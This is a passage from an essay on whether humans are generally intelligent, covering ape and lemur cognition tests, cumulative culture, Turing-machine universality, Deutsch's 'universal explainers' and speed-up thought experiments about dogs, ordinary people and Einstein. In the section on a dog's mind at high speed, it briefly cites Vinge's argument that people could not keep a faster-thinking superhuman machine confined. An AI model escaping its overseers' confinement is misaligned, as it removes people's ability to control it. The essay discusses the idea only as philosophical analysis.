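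A bigger problem for measuring generality is that very different animals get similar scores. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, found that macaques and baboons performed largely like apes. Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler (2020), in *The lemur baseline*, found that lemurs did worse than monkeys and apes on the physical tasks but matched them on the social ones, although a mouse lemur's brain takes up 1.6 cubic centimetres and a chimpanzee's about 368. Their comparisons between species excluded the tasks of copying a solution, which no lemur managed, and using a tool, which only one did. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar match between ravens and great apes. These 16 small problems show where toddlers and apes differ, but they are too coarse to show how wide a range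 of things each species could learn.

### Did people build the aircraft, or did civilisation?

If the main human advantage is learning from others, Hassabis's examples may show the breadth of a civilisation rather than of a brain. No single person could build a 747 from nothing. Its engineers inherited calculus, metallurgy and the lessons of earlier crashes. Chollet argued in the 2017 essay that most human intelligence is outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions.

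In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that the decisive human ability is copying others well enough for improvements to build up, which researchers call cumulative culture. European explorers often died in places where local hunter-gatherers lived well, because the explorers couldn't work out for themselves what the locals had learned over many generations. Some isolated groups lost the ability to make complex technology such as boats after their populations shrank. Chimpanzees also beat people on some laboratory tests of working memory.

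Prehistory fits this account. Our species is at least 200,000 years old, but people began farming only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. For more than 90 per cent of our species' history, people had brains about as large as ours but neither farmed nor wrote. They had sophisticated ways of hunting and preparing food, but an observer who saw only the first 150,000 years would have had little reason to expect that humans would one day build aircraft.

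The usual reply is that chimpanzees have had as much time as humans. The two lineages separated about six million years ago, and chimpanzees have developed some local traditions but no writing or metalwork. This suggests that time and social contact are not enough without a brain that can make use of them. However, the comparison involves only two lineages, which also differ in their hands, voices and diets, and luck may have played a part.

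Comparing what individual humans and apes can learn from others is more informative than comparing the histories of their species. A child from a foraging community who grows up in a city can become an engineer. The apes in Herrmann's study had grown up in close contact with people but still rarely copied a simple solution that someone showed them. An animal that learns so little from a demonstration can make little use of the knowledge people have accumulated.

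Yudkowsky also doubts that adding more brains explains much. He cites a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves online, led by four chess masters. The match shows how inefficiently people combine their thinking during a game, but not that Kasparov could have won without culture, since he had studied other people's games for decades. MIRI concedes something similar about Go in its reply, saying it would not expect even the most talented person to beat a professional of the lowest rank after working out the game alone.

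Culture and individual ability may have evolved together. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared two species living in similar conditions in zoos. Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean ones. The result fits the idea that natural selection for learning from others also makes animals better at learning alone. *The evolution of animal 'cultures' and social intelligence* (2007) considers how intelligence might help sustain culture and how culture might make animals smarter.

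The 747 is therefore better evidence of what one person can learn than of what one person could invent. Each part of the design had to make sense to some engineer, who had usually learned the necessary theory in a few years of study. If general intelligence includes what someone can learn from a teacher, the aircraft is evidence that humans are general. People are much narrower if it includes only what they can work out alone, since few would work out how to make bronze.

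### Is the argument circular?

LeCun complains that "general intelligence" just means human-level intelligence. If so, these comparisons are circular. In a related objection, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* asks why apes aren't the standard, since they presumably have general intelligence too.

Tests of animals can have the same bias. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* argues that it makes little biological sense to test whether an ape follows a human's pointing to hidden food, because wild apes compete for food and wouldn't expect others to reveal it. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* recalls the primatologist Christophe Boesch's complaint that researchers take culture for granted in people but demand proof of how it spreads among apes.

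Yudkowsky's ranking of coin predictors avoids the simplest form of this circularity, because the definition behind it doesn't mention people and places people below the Solomonoff inductor. The same definition can rank machines. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997, could play only chess. A variant of the algorithm behind AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, could learn Go, chess and Atari video games, so it was more general than Deep Blue, whether or not either resembled a person. Yudkowsky adds in his Arbital entry that a mind could be weaker than a human one and still learn a very wide range of things.

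Two minds are harder to rank when each can do things that the other can't, because the result depends on which tasks count and for how much. A bat's skill at identifying insects by their echoes could count as one task, or as a thousand if each kind of insect is a separate task. Yudkowsky wants to count the environments that the real world is likely to produce, but those include dark caves as well as hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that for any model that gives a system a precise score for general intelligence, an equally plausible model would give it a very different score. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* admits that nobody yet has a formal way to measure generality.

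Some rankings still hold under almost any choice of tasks. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* accepts that chess programs are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness", and the same is true of bees. A graded measure can therefore show, without circularity, that people are much more general than bees or Deep Blue, though the ranking of a raven and a chimpanzee could depend on which tasks are chosen.

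Comparing humans with other minds cannot establish Hassabis's claim that humans are "extremely general". People have been compared with only a few other kinds of mind, and they could be the most general of these without being very general. LeCun could accept that humans learn far more than chimpanzees and still maintain that humans can learn only a tiny fraction of what there is to learn. Answering him requires a claim about what a human brain could learn in principle, which is why Hassabis also appeals to Turing machines.

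## The case that humans can learn anything, given time and memory

Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is part of a bolder argument than any comparison with apes. In its strongest form, the argument is that all minds above a certain threshold can eventually master the same things, even if some are slower or have less memory. A superintelligence would then differ from a person roughly as a new laptop differs from an old one. The argument is well supported for computation, but much less so for understanding and discovery.

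### Turing's clerk

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations, and Turing designed his machine by asking what such a person does. *Turing and Post on Computability* (Epstein and Carnielli, 1989) reprints the passage. A clerk works on paper ruled into squares, like a child's arithmetic book, and Turing simplifies the page to a single row of squares. Her next step depends only on the symbols she is looking at and her "state of mind".

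Turing assumed that a clerk doing a calculation can take in only so many squares on her paper at once and has a finite number of states of mind. Nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number, so she has to compare them digit by digit, perhaps ticking them off in pencil. If she had infinitely many states of mind, some would be so alike that she would confuse them. Neither limit prevents her from calculating, because she can look several times instead of once and write down more symbols instead of holding a more complicated state of mind.

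Turing then showed how a written note could replace the state of mind. Suppose the clerk stops after every step and forgets the whole job. Before stopping, she leaves a note explaining how to carry out the next step and how to write the next note. If she is adding two long numbers, for instance, the note has to record which column she has reached and whether to carry a one. The note and the symbols on the paper determine the rest of the calculation, so another clerk, or a machine, could take over at any point.

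Turing called this argument an appeal to intuition, not a proof. It covers only calculation by fixed rules. The logician Emil Post independently reached a very similar analysis in the same year. He saw it as a discovery about the limits of human mathematical power, and thought it needed continual checking. People who call humans universal, however, use the same analysis to show how much humans can do.

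### Why the argument needs paper

A machine with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states. If its rules are fixed and it has no contact with anything outside it, each state determines the next, so once a state recurs, the machine repeats everything that followed it the first time. A state must recur within 2ⁿ steps. For example, a machine with three bits can count from 0 to 7, but then it must return to a number it has already used.

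A brain with the 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits assumed in the discussion of LeCun's count would have too many states to run through in practice. But the argument shows why time and speed cannot make a finite mind Turing complete. Running a machine a million times faster only makes it start repeating itself sooner, and running it for ever only adds more repetitions. No isolated machine of fixed size can print the digits of π for ever, because the digits never settle into a repeating cycle, but a short program with an endless tape can. Random events or outside information could break the machine's cycle, but they wouldn't give it more states, so it still couldn't distinguish more than 2ⁿ different pasts.

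External memory removes this limit. Each extra bit of storage doubles the number of states the clerk and her paper can be in together, and there is no maximum if she can always fetch more paper. Turing described some of what his machine writes as erasable rough notes to "assist the memory".

The part that reads and writes the notes can be tiny. In 1962 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky described a universal machine with seven states and four symbols, so its table has at most 28 rules. Anyone who can follow those rules without mistakes and never runs out of paper can carry out any computation. In his exchange with Hassabis, LeCun conceded that a properly trained human with an endless supply of pens and paper is Turing complete, though horribly inefficient at most computations.

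Nobody has endless paper, and the universe may not contain enough matter to make it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a similar point with the physicist David Deutsch in the interview *David Deutsch*, and Deutsch replied that a limit set by cosmology is different from one set by the brain. A shortage of material for storage would limit every other mind too.

Sceptics in online debates about whether human brains are universal often point out that if 28 rules are enough for Turing completeness, an ant, with roughly a quarter of a million neurons, probably has enough hardware too. But LeCun's condition is that the human be trained, and a person can learn a new table of rules from a sheet of instructions, whereas nobody can teach an ant to follow whatever table they choose. Turing completeness therefore doesn't explain what sets humans apart unless it includes the ability to learn new rules.

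### The ceiling on computing power

In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) doubted that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs. He drew an analogy with the theory of computation, in which every machine above a certain threshold can simulate every other, "albeit some slower and others faster". So no kind of computer is as far beyond Turing machines as Turing machines are beyond finite-state machines.

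Quantum computers may solve some problems much faster, but an ordinary Turing machine can compute every function they can. Deutsch, who founded the field, proved that a universal quantum computer can simulate any other quantum computer. Mathematicians can define devices that compute more functions than a Turing machine, but nobody knows how to build one.

But "slower" can mean enormously slower. Suppose the clerk simulates another mind by hand, one with 10¹⁴ synapses, each described by 32 bits and updated once per simulated second. At 3,000 characters to a page and 8 bits to a character, the description alone fills about 130 billion pages. If each update takes her one second, simulating one second of the other mind's thought takes about 3.2 million years.

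The simulation is possible in principle, so Aaronson's point about computation holds. But if during that second the other mind sees why a theorem is true, the clerk who correctly updated the 10¹⁴ numbers may still have no idea that the calculation had anything to do with a theorem.

### Executing, understanding and finding

Executing a procedure, understanding it and inventing it are separate abilities, and Turing completeness guarantees only the first. A schoolchild can follow the steps of long division without knowing why they give the right answer, and an adult may understand why but would never have invented them.

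Several contributors to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion of Deutsch's views, distinguish between computing something and understanding it. One says that with an infinite notebook and unlimited time he could probably compute a value of the Ackermann function, which has a short definition but whose values soon become too large to write out. He doesn't think this would help him understand the result, and he adds that people can also understand things without computing them. Another says that at kindergarten age he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, but without knowing what it was for. If he had forgotten a rule, he couldn't have worked it out again.

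The second contributor also considers a remark that Deutsch attributes to Einstein: "My pencil and I are more clever than I." Einstein's notes helped him understand because he took the important results back into his head, where he could reason with them further. In the simulation run by Turing's clerk, most of what matters stays on the paper. The clerk's attention is also limited, so the clerk can work through a long formula correctly, a few symbols at a time, without ever grasping it as a whole.

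Finding a procedure is a separate problem. In a dialogue with the psychologist Steven Pinker, which Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch says that a universal machine can be programmed to speak any language but has none built in. Once computers are large enough, he says, the real problem is "creating the knowledge to write the program".

If there is no deadline, brute force can sometimes supply that knowledge. The clerk could try every possible program, starting with the shortest and running each a little further in turn so that one that never stops doesn't hold up the others. If she has a mechanical way to check an answer, as she would for a formal proof, she will eventually find a program that produces a correct one, if one exists. But there are 2³⁰⁰ possible programs just 300 bits long, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms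 in the observable universe. Counting this as discovery makes the claim about eventual range true for such problems, but nearly useless. Brute force also fails without a mechanical check, and no known procedure can recognise a good scientific explanation the way a computer can recognise a valid proof.

### Universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that people can do more than execute instructions because they are "universal explainers", able to explain anything that can be explained. According to *Book Review*, a summary of the book, he means by a good explanation one that accounts for what we observe and is hard to vary. The Greek myth that winter comes because a goddess is mourning her daughter is easy to vary, since another god with another grievance would do as well. The explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis is hard to vary, because changing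 its details would spoil its prediction that the southern hemisphere has winter during the northern summer.

In the interview with Patel, Deutsch divides his case into hardware and software. He says the brain is Turing complete, so its only hardware limits are speed and memory, and people can extend both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, the same technology could make our own thinking just as fast. He gives a similar answer to the suggestion that some minds have special circuits for abilities such as mathematical insight. Such a circuit is still a computer exchanging signals with the rest of the brain, so an artificial device that sent the same signals could replace it.

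This argument allows adding new circuits to the brain, which goes far beyond speeding up a mind or giving it paper. Someone with a new circuit for mathematical insight has a different brain, so what she can learn doesn't show what she could have learned before. A contributor to the online discussion accepts that a gradually augmented version of himself might come to understand anything, but denies that this future self could explain it all to his present self.

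The software half concerns concepts that humans might be inherently unable to grasp. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if the missing capacity is speed or memory, computers can supply it. If no amount of automation could supply it, he argues, then Rees is claiming that the world is not explicable, which Deutsch calls "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

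That doesn't follow, because something could be explicable to one mind and not to another. Chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory, but that doesn't make it supernatural. To rule out a similar limit for humans, Deutsch needs explanation to have a threshold, as computation does, so that a mind can explain either everything or nothing. He believes there is such a threshold and that humans crossed it in a single "jump to universality", while animals' cleverness comes from elaborate inherited programs and involves no explaining.

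Deutsch argues that a mind confined to a fixed range of ideas will eventually meet problems it can't solve, because we can't predict which ideas a problem will require. In 1900, nobody looking for ways to generate more electricity would have expected the answer to involve the uranium atom. A machine that couldn't think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power.

The example shows why range matters, but it doesn't show that human range is complete. People had a concept of atoms and were able to extend it. If some other problem needed a concept that no human could form, people working on it would get stuck just as the machine did, and to them it might look like an ordinary unsolved problem.

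The main weakness is that there is no theorem about explanation like the one about computation. Turing proved that a universal machine exists by describing one, but nobody has described a universal explainer or shown that its program would fit in a human brain. Deutsch allows that there could be intermediate levels of universality, but "tentatively" assumes there are none because he knows of no plausible argument for them.

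### Questions that may be closed to human minds

Several philosophers and scientists hold that human understanding has permanent gaps, a view known as cognitive closure. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes "problems", which people may be able to solve, from "mysteries", which human minds cannot solve. Rats can learn many mazes, but they can't learn one in which the correct turns follow the prime numbers. Chomsky sees no reason to think that humans are free of similar limits, since they are also animals with a particular biology.

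The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that any mind with a definite structure is likely to find some hypotheses easy to consider and others impossible. The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks humans cannot understand how the brain produces consciousness. In his view, some ordinary natural property of the brain explains it, but humans cannot form the concept of that property. He argues that we know consciousness only through introspection and the brain only through observation, and that neither can lead us to the property that connects them.

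In the interview with Patel, Deutsch replies that anyone who calls a problem insoluble must explain why. Mathematicians have done this by proving, for instance, that no program can decide correctly for every program whether it will eventually stop. That result limits every computer, so it gives no reason to rank humans below other minds. Deutsch also argues that it need not limit understanding. If a law of physics contained a function that nobody could compute, physicists could still write down the law and study the function's properties, even though they could not make all the predictions.

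Chomsky's example of rats suggests that closure is possible, but it doesn't show which questions, if any, are closed to people. McGinn does try to give the explanation Deutsch asks for. His argument seems to require that new concepts come from introspection or observation, but physics has counterexamples. Nobody has observed an electric field directly, and physicists arrived at the concept by asking what would explain the effects they could observe. People might eventually arrive at a concept that explains consciousness in the same way, though McGinn's pessimism is reasonable after centuries of work on the problem.

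The demand for an explanation applies to Deutsch too. Nobody has proved that there is a limit, but that doesn't show there isn't one, and he admits to Patel that no experiment could refute his view.

### If people are universal, why do they differ so much?

Patel asks Deutsch whether the Americans who scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey could create the theory of quantum computing. Patel says this group made up between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans and couldn't reliably do things such as add up a bank deposit slip.

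Deutsch answers that such differences are in software, except in cases of brain damage. His friend Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he isn't motivated enough to learn it. By contrast, some of Deutsch's relatives had to migrate and quickly learned languages they had never meant to speak. Patel objects that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch replies that the correlation doesn't establish its cause, and that some unnoticed feature of how adults treat children might produce it.

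His reply about the twins isn't very convincing, since he can't say what the feature is. But the twin studies don't settle the question either. Pinker explains in the dialogue with Deutsch that heritability measures how much of the variation within a group is due to genetic differences, not how intelligent any one person is. It also doesn't show what someone with a low score could learn with no deadline.

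Some supporters of universality go further. According to *Episode 53*, a podcast on universality and IQ, Hall argues that if everyone is a universal explainer, everyone has an equal capacity to learn. This doesn't follow, because two computers can both be universal even if one is a million times faster, and the faster one can meet a deadline that the slower one misses.

If universality is all-or-nothing, there should also be a boundary between people who have it and people who don't, and sceptics in the online debates ask at what IQ it lies. Supporters usually answer that it lies below almost everyone, and that the exceptions are like broken laptops, which don't show that laptops in general can't compute. One supporter finds it hard to believe that an ordinary person would fail to understand a single theorem by the mathematician Terence Tao after a whole life of trying, with every need met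 and experts on call. Nobody has run that trial, and success would show only that the person could understand a proof that Tao had already found.

Deutsch's distinction between hardware and software makes it unclear what counts as a mind's range. He guesses that even an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone rewired it neuron by neuron. If a mind's range includes whatever its hardware could do with different software, then apes are as general as people. If it includes only what a mind can reach from the software it has, then people with different software may not all have the same range.

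### Solving a problem by building the solver

The claim also becomes true by definition if help from computers counts. If people built an AI that solved a problem no human could solve unaided, humans would then have solved it, and the same would go for anything else that a machine they built could do. In that sense, parents who never learned calculus can solve an integral if their daughter can.

Deutsch argues that computers can make up for whatever speed and memory we lack. A computer that stores a table or multiplies large numbers does the same job as a clerk's paper and pencil, and the person using it can still follow the reasoning. But when a Go program recommends a move, a player may be able to play it without understanding why it is good. If she later studies the program's games and begins to find similar moves in new positions, her own ability has grown.

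## What the speed-up thought experiment shows

Imagining a person's mind running faster is a way to test whether she fails at a task only because she thinks too slowly. If she would still fail at the higher speed, something else is stopping her. Because the experiment gives her nothing except more time to think, it seems to avoid a problem with computer help, which is that it can be hard to say how much of the solution is her own. Writers have tried the experiment on dogs, ordinary people and Einstein, and they disagree partly because they add different things to the mind along with speed.

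### A dog's mind at high speed

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gives an early version of the thought experiment in *Technological Singularity* (1993), where he argues that people could not keep a superhuman machine confined. He asks the reader to imagine being locked up at home by captors who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would surely find a way out within a few years, and three years for the prisoner are about 95 seconds for the captors.

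Vinge calls this kind of advantage "weak superhumanity". Strong superhumanity would take more than speed, and he illustrates the difference with a dog: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" A dog's mind running at a million times normal speed would live those thousand years in less than nine hours.

He gives no argument for the answer "no", but dogs provide some evidence for it. A twelve-year-old dog has lived twice as long as a six-year-old child, yet the child can learn to read and the dog can't. The toddlers in Herrmann's study were also far better at copying a solution than chimpanzees who were, on average, several times their age. At these ages, lack of time can't explain the differences. Nobody has observed a dog for a thousand years, but old dogs show no sign of getting closer to learning arithmetic.

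Vinge later applied the same idea to people. In an email discussion with Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he considered uploads, which are computer simulations of particular brains. He wrote that faster uploads would look superhuman from outside but "would not become much greater within themselves", and that even immortality would leave them within "the compass of the original blueprint". This is hard to doubt for dogs, but it leaves open how much the human blueprint allows.

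### Twenty poodles and a program

In October 1997, Bostrom (1997), in *Genius dogs*, asked the Extropians list, an email forum for enthusiasts of future technology, whether a human brain would become a superintelligence if it ran fast enough, and whether a dog's would. His own answer started from Turing's clerk. A person with enough scrap paper, time and patience can carry out any computation. Whatever a superintelligence does is presumably a computation too, so a sped-up person following the right program could do it. Bostrom thought that even dogs could, and he gave a recipe:

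1. Take twenty poodles.
2. Train them for a few months in the basic operations of a Turing machine. Coloured lights give them the input, and they answer by pushing with a paw.
3. Upload their brains to an enormous computer.
4. Show them a virtual tape by stimulating their simulated optic nerves, and read their answers from their simulated motor nerves.
5. Write the instructions on the tape, so that the dogs don't have to remember them.
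6. Take the majority's answer at each step, because a bored dog makes mistakes but all twenty won't get bored at once. Give any dog that disagrees a virtual electric shock.
7. Run a "universal intelligence algorithm" on the resulting machine, or a simulation of a human genius's brain.

The poodles learn nothing after step 6. By then they can push in the right way when they see certain lights, which makes them a slow and unreliable computer processor. The genius appears only in step 7, and it comes from whoever wrote the program. The same dogs would produce payslips if they ran a program that prints payslips, and an ordinary processor running the original program would produce the same works of genius. So the recipe shows what a program could do, which doesn't answer the original question of what a fast dog could do.

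The replies on the list made this objection in several ways. In *Re: Genius dogs*, the programmer Hal Finney pointed out that the recipe assumes someone already has a superintelligent program, which would run better on a computer than on a pack of dogs (Finney, 1997). He thought the interesting question was how hard the program would be to create. Yudkowsky (1997) wrote, "It isn't the human that's superintelligent, it's the program." The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg added that the dogs were no more intelligent in this system than neurons are in a brain. Sandberg (1997) also insisted that an uploaded dog would remain a dog even if it lived for millennia.

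Several of them mentioned the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Many of his opponents reply that the person is just one part of a system, and that the whole system understands. Bostrom (1997) accepted the equivalent point about the poodles in his answer to the list, agreeing that only the whole system would be superintelligent.

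Yudkowsky's answer is clearly right about the poodles, but a person could read the program and learn it. When a schoolchild gets a sum right using long division, we credit the child, not the method. Bostrom guessed that a universal intelligence algorithm might be simple enough to memorise, perhaps a few properties of a neural network and a rule for how it learns. A person who memorised the rule could then take credit for using it, as the child does with long division. But what a short rule learns can fill billions of pages, and those would still be outside the person's head, so the person would have mastered the rule but nothing the network learned by it.

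### A person's own reasoning

Finney then asked a question that was not covered in the recipe. If a genie made someone think a million times faster, would that person be a superintelligence "simply in terms of applying his own native reasoning powers"?

Finney had argued in an earlier debate that an average person would never come up with general relativity or quantum mechanics, no matter how long he thought. He suggested testing this by giving an average person hard problems from Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, and unlimited time to solve them. Such a test could be informative, since ordinary IQ tests often have time limits, which make it hard to tell a slow solver from someone who would never succeed. Finney's only stated worry was cheating. But even a perfect score would show only that the person could solve puzzles designed to have neat answers, not that he could come up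 with a theory like relativity.

Bostrom answered that the sped-up person would be a superintelligence if he had enough motivation, some way to avoid going mad from sensory deprivation, and had been taught a universal intelligence algorithm. Sensory deprivation would be a problem because one second on the clock would feel like eleven and a half days. The last condition changes the subject again, because Finney had asked about the person's own reasoning, and Bostrom assumed that the person had already been given the most important discovery he would need.

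Bostrom also imagined giving an arbitrarily powerful computer, with cameras and robot arms, to a person of normal intelligence who knows the basics of programming. He suggested that with less than a week of teaching, this person could program the computer to become superintelligent. He thought a sufficiently wasteful method, such as simulating evolution, might be short enough to write on the back of an envelope. In his view, a clever person might find such a method in a few months or even an afternoon, and nobody had bothered because it would be too inefficient to use.

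If he is right, a short lesson could enable ordinary people to build a mind far beyond their own, but it doesn't follow that the lesson would give them such a mind. Nor does a student's success after a week of teaching show that he could have discovered the method himself. One contributor, who signed himself The Low Golden Willow (1997), thought that everyone already knew the method. He described the universal algorithm as doing many things, seeing which works best and repeating, which anyone can do without a lesson. Whether speed would make it powerful depends on the kind of search, as the arithmetic below shows.

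### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes these cases better by distinguishing three forms of superintelligence, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book's third chapter. Speed superintelligence is a faster human mind, quality superintelligence is a mind that can do what humans in practice can't, and collective superintelligence is many smaller minds working together.

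The three forms are good at different tasks, so they differ in what Bostrom calls direct reach. But any of them could eventually build the other two and use them for the remaining tasks, so their indirect reach is the same. Present-day humans also have this indirect reach if they will one day be able to build a superintelligence.

One participant asked, in effect, whether a quality superintelligence is just a very fast human, since a person with enough paper can run any program. But someone who runs a program by hand gets the task done without being able to do it herself, so the task is at most within her indirect reach, not her direct reach. Bostrom thinks a quality superintelligence could solve some problems that are, for practical purposes, beyond the direct reach of a speed superintelligence. He also describes problems that would defeat a loosely organised group of minds, though perhaps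 not a speed superintelligence. These would have many interdependent parts and no way to check a solution one step at a time, and they might need concepts too deep or complicated for present-day humans to discover or use.

The poodles lack even indirect reach, because they can run a superintelligent program only if someone else writes it. They would presumably never write one themselves, even in a thousand years of dog life. People write programs, and some of them already do things their programmers can't. This is a large difference between humans and dogs, and it doesn't depend on whether human direct reach has a limit.

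Arguments that humans are generally intelligent are usually about what people can do themselves, because crediting people with whatever their machines can do would make the claim true by definition.

### What a speed-up changes

None of these writers states the argument about speed formally, but it can be done. Let *S*(*t*) be the set of tasks a mind can master in *t* hours of subjective time, with its structure, memory and access to information held fixed. Each task is considered separately, so the mind can spend all *t* hours on it. Extra time never removes a task from the set, so *S*(*t*) grows or stays the same as *t* increases.

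1. If the deadline is *D* hours away on the clock, a mind at normal speed has *D* hours to think. It can master the tasks in *S*(*D*).
2. A mind with speed-up factor *k* has *kD* hours to think before the same deadline. It can master the tasks in *S*(*kD*), which include everything in *S*(*D*) and perhaps more.
3. If there is no deadline, both minds can have any amount of thinking time. The normal one reaches *t* hours of thought after *t* hours on the clock, and the fast one after *t*/*k*. So a task that either could master after some finite amount of thought is one that both could master.

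The two minds therefore have the same eventual range. A few invented figures show what changes and what doesn't:

| Task | Thinking time needed | Clock time at *k* = 1,000 | Clock time at *k* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the rules of a card game | 3 hours | 11 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| Learning Latin from books | 2,000 hours | 2 hours | 7 seconds |
| Mastering a very large subject | 600 years | 7 months | 5 hours |
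| A task outside the eventual range | No amount is enough | Never | Never |

Speed can make a narrow mind general if "general" means able to master many tasks by a deadline, but not if it refers to the range of tasks the mind could eventually master. A human lifespan is one such deadline, as the 600-year subject shows. Two people could therefore agree about what a fast mind would achieve and still disagree about whether speed had made it more general.

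The result also depends on defining tasks without deadlines. Almost no one can write a sonnet within ten seconds of hearing the subject, however long they practise. At *k* = 1,000, the ten seconds become about two and three-quarter hours of thought, which is enough. If writing a sonnet in ten seconds counts as a different task from writing a sonnet, speed does add to the range of tasks a person can eventually do, though the added tasks are familiar ones done sooner.

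A speed-up can show that someone failed at a problem only because she was too slow, but it can't show that she could never solve it. If extra thinking time alone is enough for her to solve the problem, she failed before only because she was too slow. If she still fails after a thousand years, she might be incapable of solving it, or she might need two thousand. No finite trial can distinguish these possibilities by itself, so a claim that she could never do a task needs a separate argument about the mind's structure or memory.

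### Time, memory and data

Hassabis's claim about what a brain could learn was conditional on it having enough time, memory and data. A speed-up provides only more time. Someone who has never heard how many people live in a particular village can't work it out by thinking for a century in a sealed room. She needs data, and thinking faster often doesn't make data arrive sooner.

Memory limits a fast mind too, since any isolated mind of fixed size must eventually repeat itself. Vinge wrote that after only a few thousand years, a mind that stayed at the same capacity would look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person". At *k* = 1,000,000, the mind would experience five thousand years in less than two days. Paper or computer files would delay the loop, but with them the thought experiment would no longer test speed alone.

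More paper might not help with the few items a person can hold in mind at once. Bostrom puts this number at four or five and expects that machines could have larger working memories. One participant in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion suggested that evolution might have kept ours small because the mind may have to try the items in every possible order. Five items have 120 orders and nine have 362,880, so the larger memory would take about 3,000 times as much work. This account of the brain is speculative, but it shows how extra speed could be used to produce a different kind of ability. An engineer with hardware 3,000 times faster than a brain could run the same mind 3,000 times faster, or run a mind that holds nine items at once at roughly normal speed. Only the first is the speed-up that the thought experiment describes. The second changes the mind's structure and might let it solve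 problems that the first never would.

### How much a search gains from speed

Even with unlimited memory and all the necessary data, the benefit of a speed-up varies enormously from one problem to another. A blind search tries every possible answer. If an answer is a string of *n* bits, there are 2ⁿ candidates, and each extra bit doubles the work. A million is almost exactly 2²⁰, so a mind running a million times faster can search answers about 20 bits longer in the same time. If it could just get through all the 40-bit candidates before its deadline, it can now get through all the 60-bit ones. At 8 bits to a character, the extra 20 bits are two and a half characters of text. To search all the 300-bit programs by the same deadline, the mind would have to run 2²⁶⁰, or about 10⁷⁸, times faster than its original speed.

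Many problems are much easier than this. Suppose a lamp lights only when sixty switches are all in the right position. With no other feedback, the only way to light it is to try the 2⁶⁰ possible settings, about a billion billion. If a dial shows how many switches are right, sixty trials are enough, because you can flip each switch in turn and flip it back if the number falls. The Low Golden Willow's rule of trying things and keeping what works best would succeed quickly with the dial, but with only the lamp it would be no better than blind search, because every wrong setting looks equally bad.

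| How the work grows with the size of the problem, *n* | What a million-fold speed-up buys |
|---|---|
| In proportion to *n* | A problem a million times larger |
| In proportion to *n*² | A problem a thousand times larger |
| Doubling with each step in *n* | A problem 20 steps larger |

A mind that can find or invent a measure of partial progress therefore gains far more than one that is only fast. Scientists do something like this when they notice that a failed theory got part of the answer right.

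### Einstein, a thousand times faster

Scott Aaronson and the psychologist Steven Pinker had the most developed argument over a sped-up mind on Aaronson's blog. Pinker had called general intelligence a meaningless concept and said that there would be no superintelligence, "just better and better gadgets". Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, admitted that he had no definition of superintelligence and instead gave the example of an AI that says whatever Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. In a year, it would think what Einstein would have thought in a thousand years at his peak.

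Pinker's first main objection was that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein did less well in quantum physics, and Pinker thought his call for a world government naive. A sped-up Einstein would produce his weaker ideas faster too. Pinker's second main objection was that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a thousandfold faster search "would be a rounding error". Progress depends on searching the right small part of the possible theories, which takes good thinking. He added that experiments take time however fast physicists think.

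A thousandfold speed-up lets a blind search cover only about ten more bits, so Pinker is right that speed alone would achieve little. But Aaronson replied that his example started with a mind as good as Einstein's at finding shortcuts and then made it faster, and this answers the objection. Einstein needed about ten years to get from special to general relativity, which would take less than four days at *k* = 1,000. If the fast version has the same information and doesn't have to wait for other people, the conclusion follows from *S*(*kD*).

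We know roughly what Einstein could do in fifty years of work, but nobody has observed what he could do in a thousand. Aaronson concedes that the extra centuries might produce little more, though he calls that "a radical, non-obvious position". One reason to take it seriously is that Einstein spent much of his last three decades looking for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism and did not find one. His failure isn't conclusive, because physicists still lacked important data about nuclear forces, which he would have seen if he had lived longer.

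In a comment on the post, the computer scientist Ernest Davis proposed replacing Einstein in the experiment with a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwinian evolution. Davis expects that this man, thinking a thousand times faster, would produce thousands of mediocre papers and no breakthrough. Yet he doubts that Einstein was a thousand times more intelligent than this man, who might have had an equally high IQ. If speed wouldn't help the mediocre scientist, Davis argues, we can't be confident how much it would help Einstein.

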